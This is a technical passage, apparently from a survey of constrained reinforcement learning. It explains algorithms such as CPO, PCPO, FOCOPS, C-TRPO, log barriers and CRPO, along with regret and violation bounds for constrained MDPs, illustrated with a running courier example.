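Achiam and colleagues bound this error. Let TV(s) be the total variation distance between the two policies in state s, which is half the sum over actions of |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|. They prove that the discounted state distributions of π and π′ differ in total by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of TV(s). Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage, meaning the maximum over states of |E_{a∼π′} A_c(s, a)|. Then

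J_c(π′) ≤ surrogate cost + 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E_{s∼π} TV(s).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a changed action can alter every later state. The other converts a per-step average into a total. The same argument with the sign reversed gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward.

### One CPO update

An agent could put the whole upper bound into its constraint. Starting from a safe policy, it would then never exceed the cap. Achiam and colleagues derive this update but don't use it, because its steps would be tiny when γ is close to 1. CPO constrains the surrogate alone and adds a trust region. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In round k it looks for the policy π that will

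maximise E_{s∼π_k, a∼π} A_r(s, a)

subject to J_c(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E_{s∼π_k, a∼π} A_c(s, a) ≤ d

and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ,

where A_r is the reward advantage. For a neural network this is still too hard to solve exactly. But a small step barely bends the surrogates, so CPO treats them as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, u the gradient of the reward surrogate, v the gradient of the cost surrogate, z = J_c(π_k) − d the current excess cost, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The problem becomes

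maximise u·Δ subject to z + v·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

This problem has a dual with only two unknowns, however large the network is: a multiplier λ for the cost and a multiplier μ for the trust region. The dual is to minimise

(u − λv)ᵀH⁻¹(u − λv)/(2μ) − λz + μδ over λ ≥ 0 and μ > 0,

and the solution gives the step Δ = H⁻¹(u − λv)/μ. Write q_uu = uᵀH⁻¹u, q_uv = uᵀH⁻¹v and q_vv = vᵀH⁻¹v. If the cost constraint has no effect on the step, then λ = 0 and μ = √(q_uu/(2δ)). Otherwise

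λ = (q_uv + μz)/q_vv and μ² = (q_uu − q_uv²/q_vv)/(2δ − z²/q_vv).

The quantity q_uv measures how much a step that increases reward also increases cost, so λ is large when increasing reward conflicts with limiting cost. CPO computes λ from scratch in every round, while a primal-dual method adjusts its value from the previous round.

If z²/q_vv exceeds 2δ, the boundary of the linearised constraint lies outside the trust region. For a safe policy (z < 0), the whole trust region is then safe and CPO ignores the cost. For an unsafe one (z > 0), no policy within reach satisfies the constraint, and CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost:

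Δ = −√(2δ/q_vv) · H⁻¹v.

Because of these approximations, the proposed step can still violate the original constraints. CPO therefore ends each round with a line search, which shortens the step until it satisfies both the surrogate cost constraint and the trust-region constraint, as estimated from the recorded data.

Inverting H is the computationally demanding step. The largest policy in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues has about 9,000 parameters, so H would have about 81 million entries. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹u and H⁻¹v from products of H with vectors, without building the inverse.

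With d = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, a courier that starts at p = 0.1 and uses p as its only parameter moves to 0.142, 0.192, 0.247 and then 0.25. It stays there because any increase would break the cap and any decrease would lose reward. The multiplier is 0 for the first three updates and 6, its correct value, in the fourth. A courier that starts at p = 0.6 can't reach 0.25 within the trust region, so it takes five recovery steps, down to about 0.255, before an ordinary update brings it to 0.25.

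### The worst-case guarantee

Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(KL/2). Combined with the bound above, it limits the cost of the new policy whenever CPO's problem has a solution:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the term after d is 0.1414 × 0.099/0.0001, or about 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings because the violation it allows is larger than any possible cost. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With the same ε, the permitted excess is then about 563, while the largest possible discounted cost is 200 and their thresholds were 10 or less.

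Shrinking the trust region enough to make the bound useful is impractical. If ε stays the same, the excess shrinks with the square root of δ, so reducing it from 140 to 1 requires a δ about 20,000 times smaller. The value of ε also shrinks when the two policies are similar in every state, but the trust region limits only their average difference over visited states. The policy can therefore change completely in a state that the agent rarely visits, and ε can stay large.

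The theorem also assumes that the agent solves the surrogate problem exactly. The practical algorithm uses samples, linearised constraints and an approximate inverse, and the bound doesn't cover the resulting errors. The argument for CPO therefore depends on how accurate the surrogate is for small steps, which has to be tested experimentally.

### CPO's experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by running round a large circle but incurs a cost whenever it is outside a narrow strip through the middle. In the Gather task, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

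| Robot and task | Threshold d | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50 to 65 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 |
| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 15 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 |

The main comparison was with a primal-dual baseline that took the same kind of trust-region step but learned λ with the ordinary update. CPO brought the constrained cost close to the threshold in all five settings and tracked it almost exactly with the point mass. The baseline usually ended within the threshold but often exceeded it during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost was roughly acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then spiked. Running made far more reward available outside the strip, so the λ needed to keep the ant inside rose faster than the update could increase λ. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point mass within the threshold but could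 reduce the reward substantially.

A comparison with fixed penalties shows why the multiplier has to adapt. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced a policy that pursued reward and accumulated very high costs. With a penalty of 5, the ant avoided cost and never learned to earn any reward. The courier's behaviour flips in the same way as the penalty passes 6, but Achiam and colleagues had no formula for predicting where the flip would occur in Ant-Circle.

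In every setting except Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues had CPO constrain the true cost plus a learned prediction of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. This added term is never negative, so it creates a safety margin, and it also signals a likely violation before it happens. In a separate test on the true cost, the margin offset almost all of CPO's approximation error, while CPO without it slightly exceeded the cost limit. CPO was also sensitive to how it estimated cost advantages. With the larger robots, an estimator that gave full weight to costs far in the future exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps.

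Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, write that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the threshold with high overshoot. They attribute this to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint having no influence until the policy is close to the threshold. If an update aims exactly at the threshold and the estimation error is as likely to be positive as negative, about half of the resulting policies will exceed it. Cost critics also tend to underestimate cost, as Gao, Ding and colleagues measured in CPO, which makes violations more likely.

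### Projection and first-order updates

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes the trust-region step that maximises reward, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy breaks the linearised constraint, PCPO then projects it onto the nearest policy that satisfies it. This projection always exists as long as v is not zero, so PCPO needs neither CPO's separate recovery rule nor its line search.

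From p = 0.6, PCPO's reward step takes the courier to 0.669 and the projection then takes it straight to 0.25, whereas CPO needed six updates. This large step is harmless for the courier because the surrogate is exact, but in a longer problem the projection may carry the policy far beyond the region where the surrogate is reliable. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove for unsafe starting policies accounts for this by replacing δ in CPO's bound with δ + z²/(2q_vv). For the courier at 0.6, that is 0.265 instead of 0.01. From a safe policy, PCPO has the same loose bound as CPO.

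PCPO can measure "nearest" by KL divergence or by Euclidean distance between parameters. With Euclidean distance, the correction divides the excess by the length of the cost gradient, as the minimal step of Belouadah and colleagues does. The choice of distance affects where training stops. At a constrained optimum on the boundary, u must be a multiple of v, since otherwise some small change would raise reward without raising cost. With the KL projection, PCPO's update is zero under exactly this condition. With the Euclidean projection, the update is zero where H⁻¹u is a multiple of v, which is usually a different place, so training can stop while a small change could still raise reward without raising cost.

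Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two of CPO's robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. They report 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. However, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) note in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

PCPO still needs H. Zhang and colleagues remove it by first forgetting about the network. If the agent could choose action probabilities freely in every state, the solution to CPO's problem would be

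π*(a | s) = π_k(a | s) · exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a))/μ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely and actions with a high cost advantage less likely. The trust-region multiplier μ acts as a temperature, with a small μ making the policy greedier. The second step trains the network to imitate π* on the recorded states, using ordinary gradients. This method, FOCOPS, avoids the errors from CPO's linearised problem and from the conjugate gradient method, although sampling error remains.

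Solving for λ and μ exactly requires computing Z(s), which is impractical with many actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep μ fixed and update λ with the ordinary multiplier rule. They derive this rule from the dual by assuming that the average cost advantage of π* is zero, as it is for π_k. They also discard a state from the batch once the network's policy at that state has moved too far from π_k.

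The bound of Achiam and colleagues holds for π*, but not necessarily for the network that approximates it. The learned multiplier also brings back the delay that CPO removed. Each FOCOPS update multiplies the courier's odds of going fast, p/(1 − p), by e^((6−λ)/μ), so the odds rise as long as λ is below 6, even if the courier is already over the cap. With small step sizes, p swings around 0.25 as it did under the ordinary multiplier update. FOCOPS is therefore better described as a primal-dual method with a good policy step than as a method that checks each policy before adopting it.

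### A trust region that contains only safe policies

CPO's trust region does not depend on cost, so it can include policies whose expected cost is far above the threshold, and a separate constraint has to exclude the unsafe ones. C-TRPO, a method by Milosevic and colleagues, instead changes how the distance between policies is measured. The distance grows as the new policy's expected cost nears the threshold, so that every policy within the permitted distance is safe.

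Let y = d − J_c(π_k) be the current slack and y′ the slack of the new policy. C-TRPO replaces the average KL divergence with

average KL + w · ( φ(y′) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(y′ − y) ),

where φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep at zero and w > 0 is a weight. With φ(y) = −log y, the bracket equals y′/y − 1 − log(y′/y), which goes to infinity as y′ approaches zero. If w = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single update can use up at most about 13.5% of the slack. A courier at p = 0.2, which CPO would take to the cap in one step, still has a slack of at least 0.0117 after ten updates. As w goes to zero, C-TRPO turns into CPO.

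The extra term slows the policy's approach to the cost cap but, unlike a penalty, doesn't change the objective or its optimum. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients, a policy that starts strictly inside the safe set stays safe throughout training, and its reward converges to the best that any safe policy can achieve. The proof assumes a parameterisation rich enough to represent every policy.

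In practice, updates take finite steps and rely on estimated costs. The new policy's slack y′ is unknown before the agent runs it, so C-TRPO uses the surrogate cost instead, and errors in that estimate can push the policy's true cost over the cap. For finite steps, Milosevic and colleagues prove a bound of the same type as CPO's, with δ reduced by the part that the barrier term uses up. This tightens the bound, but too little to matter at ordinary settings. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 in the earlier example would require the barrier term to use up 99.995% of δ.

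The choice of φ also weakens the barrier. Milosevic and colleagues used φ(y) = y log y in their experiments because it performed better than the logarithm. With this φ, the bracket in the practical version of the distance tends to y, not infinity, as the new policy reaches the cap, so an update can reach the boundary once the slack is well below δ/w. Only a separate rule stops it from going further, by making the distance infinite when the predicted cost exceeds the threshold.

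If the policy becomes unsafe, C-TRPO switches to steps that only reduce cost, and it resumes maximizing reward only once the cost is below 0.8d. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the policy from hovering at the boundary, where the estimates are least reliable. In tests on eight robot tasks, C-TRPO ended within the threshold and earned about as much reward as the leading methods. Its total violations during training were notably lower than those of the other high-reward methods. Removing either the barrier term or the delay before resuming reward maximization increased violations, so the reshaped trust region accounts for only part of the reduction.

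Other recent work also aims to keep the policy safe at every stage of training. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) adapt a method from constrained optimisation, aiming for an algorithm that returns a safe policy whenever the user stops it. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) projects each gradient step onto a safe region around the current network weights. If the first policy is safe and every projection has a solution, by induction all later policies are safe too. Its tests were small, covering a regression problem with harmful training labels and a simple control task with examples from a malicious expert.

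### Moving towards the safe set in stages

An agent that starts with random behaviour may be far outside the safe set and know little about where its boundary lies. Projecting onto an estimated boundary is then unreliable, and CPO's problem may have no solution within the trust region. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) requires only that each update make the policy safer. Like FOCOPS, it first optimises the action probabilities directly and then trains the network to copy the solution. The first step guarantees a solution closer to the safe set than the old policy was.

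Suppose each update halves the courier's excess cost. Starting from p = 1, the excess falls from 0.75 to below 0.01 in seven updates but never reaches zero, so every policy along the way is over the cap. The convergence theorem of Mattick and colleagues therefore covers only where training ends, whereas C-TRPO's theorem in the small-step limit also covers every policy before that. C-TRPO's guarantee doesn't apply to an agent with no safe policy to start from. Mattick and colleagues report that even the simplest version of their method matches or beats highly tuned baselines, with the clearest gain in stability early in training.

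*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) applies a similar idea to a threshold of zero, where no policy has any slack and a learned multiplier can only increase. Each update mixes the natural gradients of reward and cost (H⁻¹u and −H⁻¹v in the notation above). The mixture achieves a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available and uses the rest of the step for reward. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trust region but adds a penalty to handle problems made infeasible by poor starting policies or approximation errors.

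### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable from a condition they can check one state at a time. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for expected cost, in problems where every episode ends after a bounded number of steps and there is no discounting. Their function L gives each state an allowance for future cost. A policy π respects the allowances if, in every state s,

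Σ_a π(a | s) ( c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ) ≤ L(s).

The inequality means that the cost of the current step plus the expected allowance of the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Applying it repeatedly along an episode gives J_c(π) ≤ L(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If L(s₀) ≤ d, every policy that satisfies the inequality in every state is therefore safe. This replaces the single constraint on whole episodes with a set of linear constraints, one for each state, under which an agent can maximise reward with ordinary dynamic programming.

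The method needs a safe baseline policy to find suitable allowances. The baseline's expected future cost is a valid L, but it doesn't allow updates to use the remaining slack under the threshold. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost to each state and make it as large as the threshold permits. If this cost is the same in every state, it equals the baseline's slack divided by the expected episode length.

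Dividing the slack equally can keep the policy from reaching the optimum. In the earlier example with two districts, the fast route earns 10 in the first and 20 in the second, and d = 0.5. With "always slow" as the baseline, the slack is 0.5, and dividing it equally gives each district an allowance of 0.5. The courier may then go fast half the time in both, which earns 9.5 on average. The optimum is to go slow in the first district and fast in the second, which earns 12 but needs allowances of 0 and 1. If the new policy becomes the next baseline, no slack is left, and the courier stays at 9.5.

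Chow and colleagues prove that their allowances admit an optimal policy if the baseline is already close to an optimal one. Among other things, this requires the total variation distance between the two policies in every state to be at most the slack divided by 2T²c_max, where T is the maximum episode length and c_max the largest cost per step. With T = 100, c_max = 1 and a slack of 10, the limit is only 0.0005. Safety holds even if this condition fails, provided L is correct. The agent can compute L exactly only if it knows the transition probabilities. In large problems, a network has to estimate L, and the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

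The first tests used a two-dimensional grid world. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists a follow-up from 2019 that extended the method to simulated robots by projecting either the policy's parameters or its actions onto the set that the Lyapunov condition permits.

### Log barriers

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the barrier (1/τ) log(d − J_c(π)) to the reward. Yang, Wang and colleagues use the same barrier but replace it with a straight line close to the cap. IPO keeps the logarithm all the way to the cap, where it goes to minus infinity, so a safe policy that improves the objective in small enough steps remains safe. IPO doesn't require solving a constrained problem in each round, so it is easy to combine with PPO.

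Milosevic and colleagues point out that the penalty introduces a bias, because the best policy for the penalised objective is not the best policy for the original problem. The courier lost 1/τ in reward, and the loss is never larger in a problem with a single constraint if all randomised policies are available. Let y be the slack of the policy that maximises the barrier objective. This policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ = 1/(τy), where the Lagrangian equals the policy's reward plus λy, or 1/τ. No safe policy can earn more than this maximum, so the loss is at most 1/τ.

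A large τ makes the loss small but the objective hard to optimise. At the courier's best policy, the curvature of the objective is 36τ, so plain gradient ascent is stable there only with a step size below 1/(18τ). With τ = 20, this limit is about 0.0028, and reducing the loss from 0.05 to 0.005 requires steps ten times smaller. Larger steps can cross the barrier into the region where the logarithm is undefined. A pure log barrier therefore needs a safe starting policy, a check on each step and accurate cost estimates.

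### Switching between reward and cost steps

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, extends CPO's recovery rule into a complete algorithm. In each round the agent estimates J_c, then takes a step to increase reward, ignoring cost, if the estimate is at most d plus a small tolerance, or a step to decrease cost, ignoring reward, if it is higher. The designer doesn't have to set a multiplier or barrier weight, or supply a safe starting policy.

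Suppose the courier starts at p = 0 and moves by 0.05 each round, with no tolerance. It climbs to 0.25, which still satisfies the cap, so it moves on to 0.30. It then steps back to 0.25 and keeps alternating between the two. The violation during training is never more than one step, but it recurs every second round. The steps have to shrink for the policy itself to settle.

CRPO deals with this by returning a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check. In the courier example, the policies that passed were 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, followed by 0.25 repeatedly. All of them are safe, and over a long run their average reward approaches the optimal 5.5. For finite problems with a separate policy entry for each state and action, Xu, Liang and Lan proved that the returned policy's expected shortfall in reward and expected excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after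 T updates, provided the tolerance shrinks at the same rate. The result concerns the global optimum, unlike the theorems for neural-network primal-dual methods. However, it doesn't limit the excess cost of the policies that failed the check, which the agent also has to run during training.

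## Regret and violation bounds for learning in an unknown environment

The guarantee for CRPO covers the policy that the agent returns, but not the failed policies that it ran along the way. To include those, theorists add up the errors of every episode. Suppose the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, without discounting, and uses policy π_k in episode k. Let π* be the best policy that satisfies the cap. The regret and the cumulative violation are

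Reg(K) = Σ_k ( J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k) ) and Viol(K) = Σ_k ( J_c(π_k) − d ).

Both sums use expected returns, so an unlucky episode under a safe policy doesn't count as a violation. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, because the average error per episode then goes to zero. If the violation grows as √K, for example, the total after 10,000 episodes is about 100 and the average per episode is about 0.01.

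### Optimism about the unknown model

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions, all based on optimism under uncertainty. For each action in each state, the agent averages the rewards and costs it has observed, estimates the probability of each next state, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. After the agent has taken an action n times in a state, the interval for its cost has a width of order 1/√n. The agent then plans for the most favourable environment that the intervals allow.

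The proof for algorithms that plan with the cap itself requires that the true optimal policy look feasible in every episode and that no policy look worse than it is. The policy the agent chooses then has an estimated reward of at least J_r(π*) and an estimated cost of at most d. If its true reward is lower or its true cost is higher, the estimates must be wrong somewhere along the paths it takes, and taking those paths produces the data that correct them.

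Suppose the courier knows both rewards and that the slow route costs 0. The cost of the fast route varies between 0 and 2 from trip to trip and averages 1, but the courier knows only the range. Assume that after n fast trips the recorded average is 1 and the interval extends 1/√n to either side. An optimistic courier plans with the lower end, so it takes the fast route with probability 0.25/(1 − 1/√n), or always if this exceeds 1. The probability is 1 after one fast trip, 0.5 after four and 0.28 after 100.

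The excess over the cap is therefore about 0.25/√n. Roughly a quarter of all trips are fast, so n is about k/4 in episode k and the excess is about 0.5/√k. Summing this over K episodes gives a total violation of about √K. The courier earns more than 5.5 in each of these episodes, so all of the error is excess cost rather than lost reward.

The first algorithm, OptCMDP, also puts intervals around the transition probabilities, so it has to choose a policy and a model together. It does this by solving a larger version of the linear programme for known CMDPs. The variables are z(s, a, s′), the probability of being in state s, taking action a and moving to state s′, at each of the H steps. Constraints on z keep every transition probability inside its interval. The programme has about |S|²|A|H variables, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. OptCMDP-bonus reduces this to |S||A|H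 by planning with the observed transition frequencies and compensating for their errors with a larger optimistic adjustment to rewards and costs.

The other two algorithms avoid linear programmes. OptDual-CMDP finds the best policy for the current penalised reward, then updates λ from the optimistic estimate of the cost. OptPrimalDual-CMDP instead evaluates its current policy and shifts probability towards the better actions before updating λ, much as deep primal-dual methods do.

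The bounds below are for a single constraint and omit logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with K. B stands for √(|S| N H⁴ K), where N is the number of triples (s, a, s′) in which action a can lead from state s to state s′. N is at most |S|²|A|.

| Algorithm | Computation per episode | Regret | Violation | Can errors cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | large linear programme | B | B | no |
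| OptCMDP-bonus | smaller linear programme | B | B | no |
| OptDual-CMDP | one penalised planning problem | B + ρH√K | (1 + 1/ρ)B | yes |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | policy evaluation and a small update | B + (1 + ρ)H²√K | (1 + 1/ρ)B + H²√K | yes |

Slater's condition gives an upper bound ρ on the multiplier λ. This bound is the reward that a strictly safe policy gives up, divided by the policy's slack, and it equals 6 for the courier. Both algorithms that learn λ need ρ to set their step sizes, and OptPrimalDual-CMDP also caps λ at ρ.

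These rates omit large factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, N can be 400, which makes B about 6,300√K. If each step costs at most 1, the violation cannot exceed 10K, so the bound is informative only after about 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Violations that cancel

The last column of the table matters because of cycles like the courier's under the ordinary multiplier update, in which one fast episode is followed by three slow ones. With d = 0.25, the fast episode exceeds the cap by 0.75 and each slow one stays 0.25 below it, so the signed violation over each cycle is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. The fast episode earns 4.5 more than the optimum and each slow one earns 1.5 less, so the regret over each cycle is also zero, even though the courier exceeds the cap in a quarter of all episodes.

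Efroni and colleagues describe this as error cancellation, and define stricter versions of both measures that count only the positive terms:

Reg₊(K) = Σ_k max(0, J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)) and Viol₊(K) = Σ_k max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

The courier's Viol₊ grows by 0.75 every four episodes and reaches 1,875 after 10,000. The √K bounds for the two linear-programming algorithms hold even on the strict measures, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sums for the dual and primal-dual algorithms.

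The multiplier update explains the difference. Since the summed excess cost tracks the change in λ, a bound on λ also bounds the signed violation, but the cost can still swing far above and below the threshold. Efroni and colleagues believe that the weaker result reflects how the algorithms behave, not a gap in their proof.

How much cancellation matters depends on what the cost represents. If each unit of cost is an accident, a bound on the signed sum also bounds the expected total, which is Kd + Viol(K) over K episodes. The strict measure, Viol₊, can also give very different values to behaviours that are hard to tell apart in practice. It is zero for a courier that goes fast with probability 0.25 on every trip but grows without bound for one that goes fast on exactly every fourth trip, although both have the same long-run share of fast trips. But few operators would accept 1,000 consecutive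 fast trips, even if 3,000 slow ones then brought the signed sum back to zero.

### Convergence of the last policy

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm whose Reg₊ and Viol₊ provably grow more slowly than K. Like OptPrimalDual-CMDP, it uses optimistic estimates, but it adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

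max over π, min over λ of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) + τ( entropy of π + λ²/2 ).

As before, the entropy term removes the courier's jump from fast to slow. The second term pulls λ towards zero, and the multiplier update becomes

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d), restricted to values between 0 and λ_max,

where η is the step size. The factor 1 − ητ gradually reduces the influence of old violations. It also supplies the friction that the gradually adjusting courier lacked.

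The added terms also change where the updates settle. λ stops changing when J_c − d = τλ, so the final policy is slightly over the cap. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so suppose the courier's rewards are 1 and 0.4. The critical multiplier is then 0.6, and with τ = 0.01 the courier settles at p ≈ 0.256. A smaller τ reduces this error but also damps the updates less, so the steps must be smaller and convergence takes longer.

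Müller and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence when each policy's returns are known exactly. The last policy comes within ε of the optimal reward and of the cap after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. This is very slow, since halving ε takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. But earlier proofs for primal-dual methods with several constraints covered only the average of all the policies, while designers of deep systems usually deploy the last one.

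When the agent also has to learn the model, both strict measures grow at most as K^0.93. At that rate, reducing the average violation by a factor of 10 takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many at a √K rate. The theorem sets τ = K^(−1/7), which is still 0.14 for a million episodes. At that value, the courier's updates move toward p ≈ 0.35, well over the cap. The result rules out a permanent cycle because, for any fixed ε > 0, the share of episodes with a violation of at least ε goes to zero as K grows.

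Müller and colleagues also simulated a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating across the cap, and changing its learning rate altered the frequency of the swings but not their size. The regularised algorithm settled, but it had higher signed regret because it did not benefit from cancellation. Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment, because an advantage would have taken many more episodes to appear with the theorem's settings.

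### Pessimism about cost

Every algorithm so far breaks the cap while it learns. Without prior knowledge this is unavoidable, because the agent has to try an action to find out whether it is unsafe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives the agent a policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below d. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It runs π₀ until the pessimistic estimate of π₀'s cost falls below (d + c₀)/2. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d.

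A pessimistic courier plans with the upper end of its cost interval. A trip costs at most 2, so the courier starts at p = 0.25/2 = 0.125. The probability rises to 0.167 after four fast trips and 0.227 after 100. It never exceeds 0.25 as long as the interval contains the true cost, so the courier loses reward instead of breaking the cap. Its regret is about 6√K, or 600 over 10,000 episodes, about 1% of what the best policy earns.

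Pessimism can also stop an agent from learning. If the optimal policy contains poorly explored actions, its pessimistic cost may be above d, and the agent may never try those actions and learn that they are acceptable. Liu and colleagues prevent this by enlarging the reward bonus for uncertain actions, by more when the slack d − c₀ is small. Their proof uses a mixture of π* and π₀ with just enough π₀ to pass the pessimistic test. With the larger bonus, the best admissible policy has an estimated reward at least as high as π*'s true reward, even when π* is not admissible.

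With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer picks δ, no policy that OptPess-LP runs breaks the cap, and the regret grows as

H³/(d − c₀) · √(|S|³|A|K),

up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. Compared with OptCMDP, the zero-violation guarantee multiplies the regret bound by H/(d − c₀). The initial phase with π₀ can also be long. Its bound is of order H⁴|S|³|A| divided by the smaller of d − c₀ and its square. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, this is 40 million episodes before logarithms and constants, although the real number may be far lower.

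A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only the number c₀, not a policy that achieves it. It uses optimistic cost estimates but tightens the cap in episode k from d to d − ε_k, where ε_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The sum of these margins grows about as fast as the accumulated estimation error and cancels it, so the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. But Liu and colleagues measure this violation with the signed sum. The courier's endless cycle would also meet such a bound, since its signed violation never rises more than 0.75 above its starting value.

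### How many samples a strict cap takes

Regret measures the agent's errors while it learns, whereas sample complexity is the amount of data the agent needs to return one good policy. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) study sample complexity for discounted problems in which the agent can use a simulator to sample a next state for any state and action. They compare two goals. Relaxed feasibility allows the returned policy's reward to be up to ε below the optimum and its cost to be up to ε above the cap. Strict feasibility allows the same shortfall in reward but requires the cost to stay within the cap.

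Up to logarithms, the numbers of samples are

relaxed: |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) and strict: |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the Slater gap, the largest slack that any policy has. The relaxed bound matches the known optimum for problems with no constraint at all. The strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). With γ = 0.99, this is 100 if the safest policy is 10 below the cap and 10,000 if it is only 1 below.

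The gap ζ affects the strict bound because the agent needs a safety margin, which lowers its reward. To guarantee that it meets the true cap d, the agent must plan for a slightly lower cap, d − Δ, with Δ large enough to cover the error in its cost estimate. Lowering the cap by Δ reduces the best reward by about λΔ, where λ is the optimal multiplier. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, λ is at most about 1/((1 − γ)ζ), so keeping the loss below ε requires a margin of about ε(1 − γ)ζ. Estimating a return to within Δ takes about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³Δ²) samples, and substituting this margin for Δ gives the strict bound.

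Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They construct environments in which a cost error as small as that margin makes the optimal policy look infeasible, so the agent avoids it and loses about ε in reward. Their algorithm doesn't need ζ as an input, because it can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 from additional samples.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that learning without a simulator, where the agent can sample only the states it reaches, is no harder than learning with one, at least to leading order. For episodes of H steps, its bounds are |S||A|H³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, and both match the best possible rates. But the returned policy is a mixture of all the policies the agent ran, so strict feasibility holds for their average, and some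 of them may have broken the cap during learning.

Two papers extend the simulator results. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers both goals when there are several caps. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted sums with long-run averages, and its strict bound again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

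### From finite tables to neural networks

The regret theorems for finite problems differ in what the agent must know beforehand:

| Algorithm | Required knowledge | Growth of violation | Can errors cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | none | √K | no |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | the ratio ρ | √K | yes |
| Regularised primal-dual | the Slater gap | K^0.93 | no |
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy and its cost | zero | no |
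| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some safe policy | constant | yes |

Müller and colleagues say their algorithm, the third in the table, needs no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but their theorem uses the Slater gap to set both η and λ_max. Liu and colleagues show that OptPess-LP does not need the exact value of c₀, though it still needs the safe policy.

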